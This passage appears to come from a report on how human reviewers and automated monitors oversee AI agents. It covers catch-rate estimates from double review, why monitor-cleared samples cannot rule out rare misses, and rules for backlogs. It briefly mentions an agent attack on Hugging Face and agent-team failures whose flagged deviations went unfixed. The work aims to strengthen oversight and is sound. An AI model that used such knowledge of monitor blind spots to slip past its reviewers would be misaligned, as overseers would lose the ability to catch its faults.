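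Logged review time can give managers an earlier warning than a count of missed errors, for example when the 6-minute review shrinks to 4 minutes as the queue grows. On its own, though, review time is easy to fake, since a reviewer can leave a case open and do something else. Conklin and colleagues suggest measuring the catch rate per unit of reviewer capacity alongside the miss rate. The catch rate would be misleading without the miss rate, since in the earlier example a 3-minute review finds more bad sessions per hour than a 6-minute one but misses twice as many of those it examines.

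A team can measure how well reviewers perform on real cases by having a second person check 1,000 of the week's 10,000 sessions without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. If the first reviewer found 16 bad sessions in that sample and the second found 15, and 12 of those were the same, the first reviewer's estimated catch rate is 12/15, or 80%, and the estimated total is 16 × 15/12 = 20 bad sessions. These estimates are too optimistic if some errors are hard for everybody to spot, because both reviewers miss them. The extra reviews take 100 hours a week, or five more reviewers.

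The sample should include sessions that the automated monitor cleared, but checking them cannot prove that the monitor rarely misses anything. If people find no bad sessions among 300 chosen at random, the true rate of bad sessions is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 sessions and find none, which would take the whole team three weeks. For rare dangers, a company has to rely more on planted cases.

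A committee cannot take 40 tests a month, but it can practise on old incidents. Its staff could give members the file on the Hugging Face incident as it stood on June 27, before the attack, and ask what they would stop and what else they would want to know. Members who already know what happened would find this too easy, so less familiar cases would make better tests.

### What stops when capacity runs out

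Every team will sometimes have more work than it can do, and a written rule can settle in advance what happens then. A company could stop starting new agent runs when the unreviewed queue exceeds one day's work, or hold back a release until each committee member has had the agreed five hours. It could also let low-risk items through without review, as long as it records them as unreviewed. Without a rule, the people waiting for approval will press for faster reviews.

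Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has delayed some launches. This condition concerns software quality rather than reviewers' hours, but a company could also tie releases to a coverage ratio or a catch rate.

The rule also has to state who acts on a warning and how soon. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of them, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed the fault. OpenAI's human staff also let a test continue after noticing warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. A company should therefore record the time from each warning to a decision, and whether the decision fixed the problem.

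AI companies publish some of these figures. OpenAI has disclosed how many alerts its monitoring produced, and Anthropic has published catch rates for its paid testers and its automated monitor. No AI company appears to publish the number of items its own reviewers receive, the hours they have and the share of planted errors they catch. Researchers could study how time affects patent examiners because they knew how many hours each examiner had. With similar figures from AI companies, outsiders could calculate the coverage ratio.
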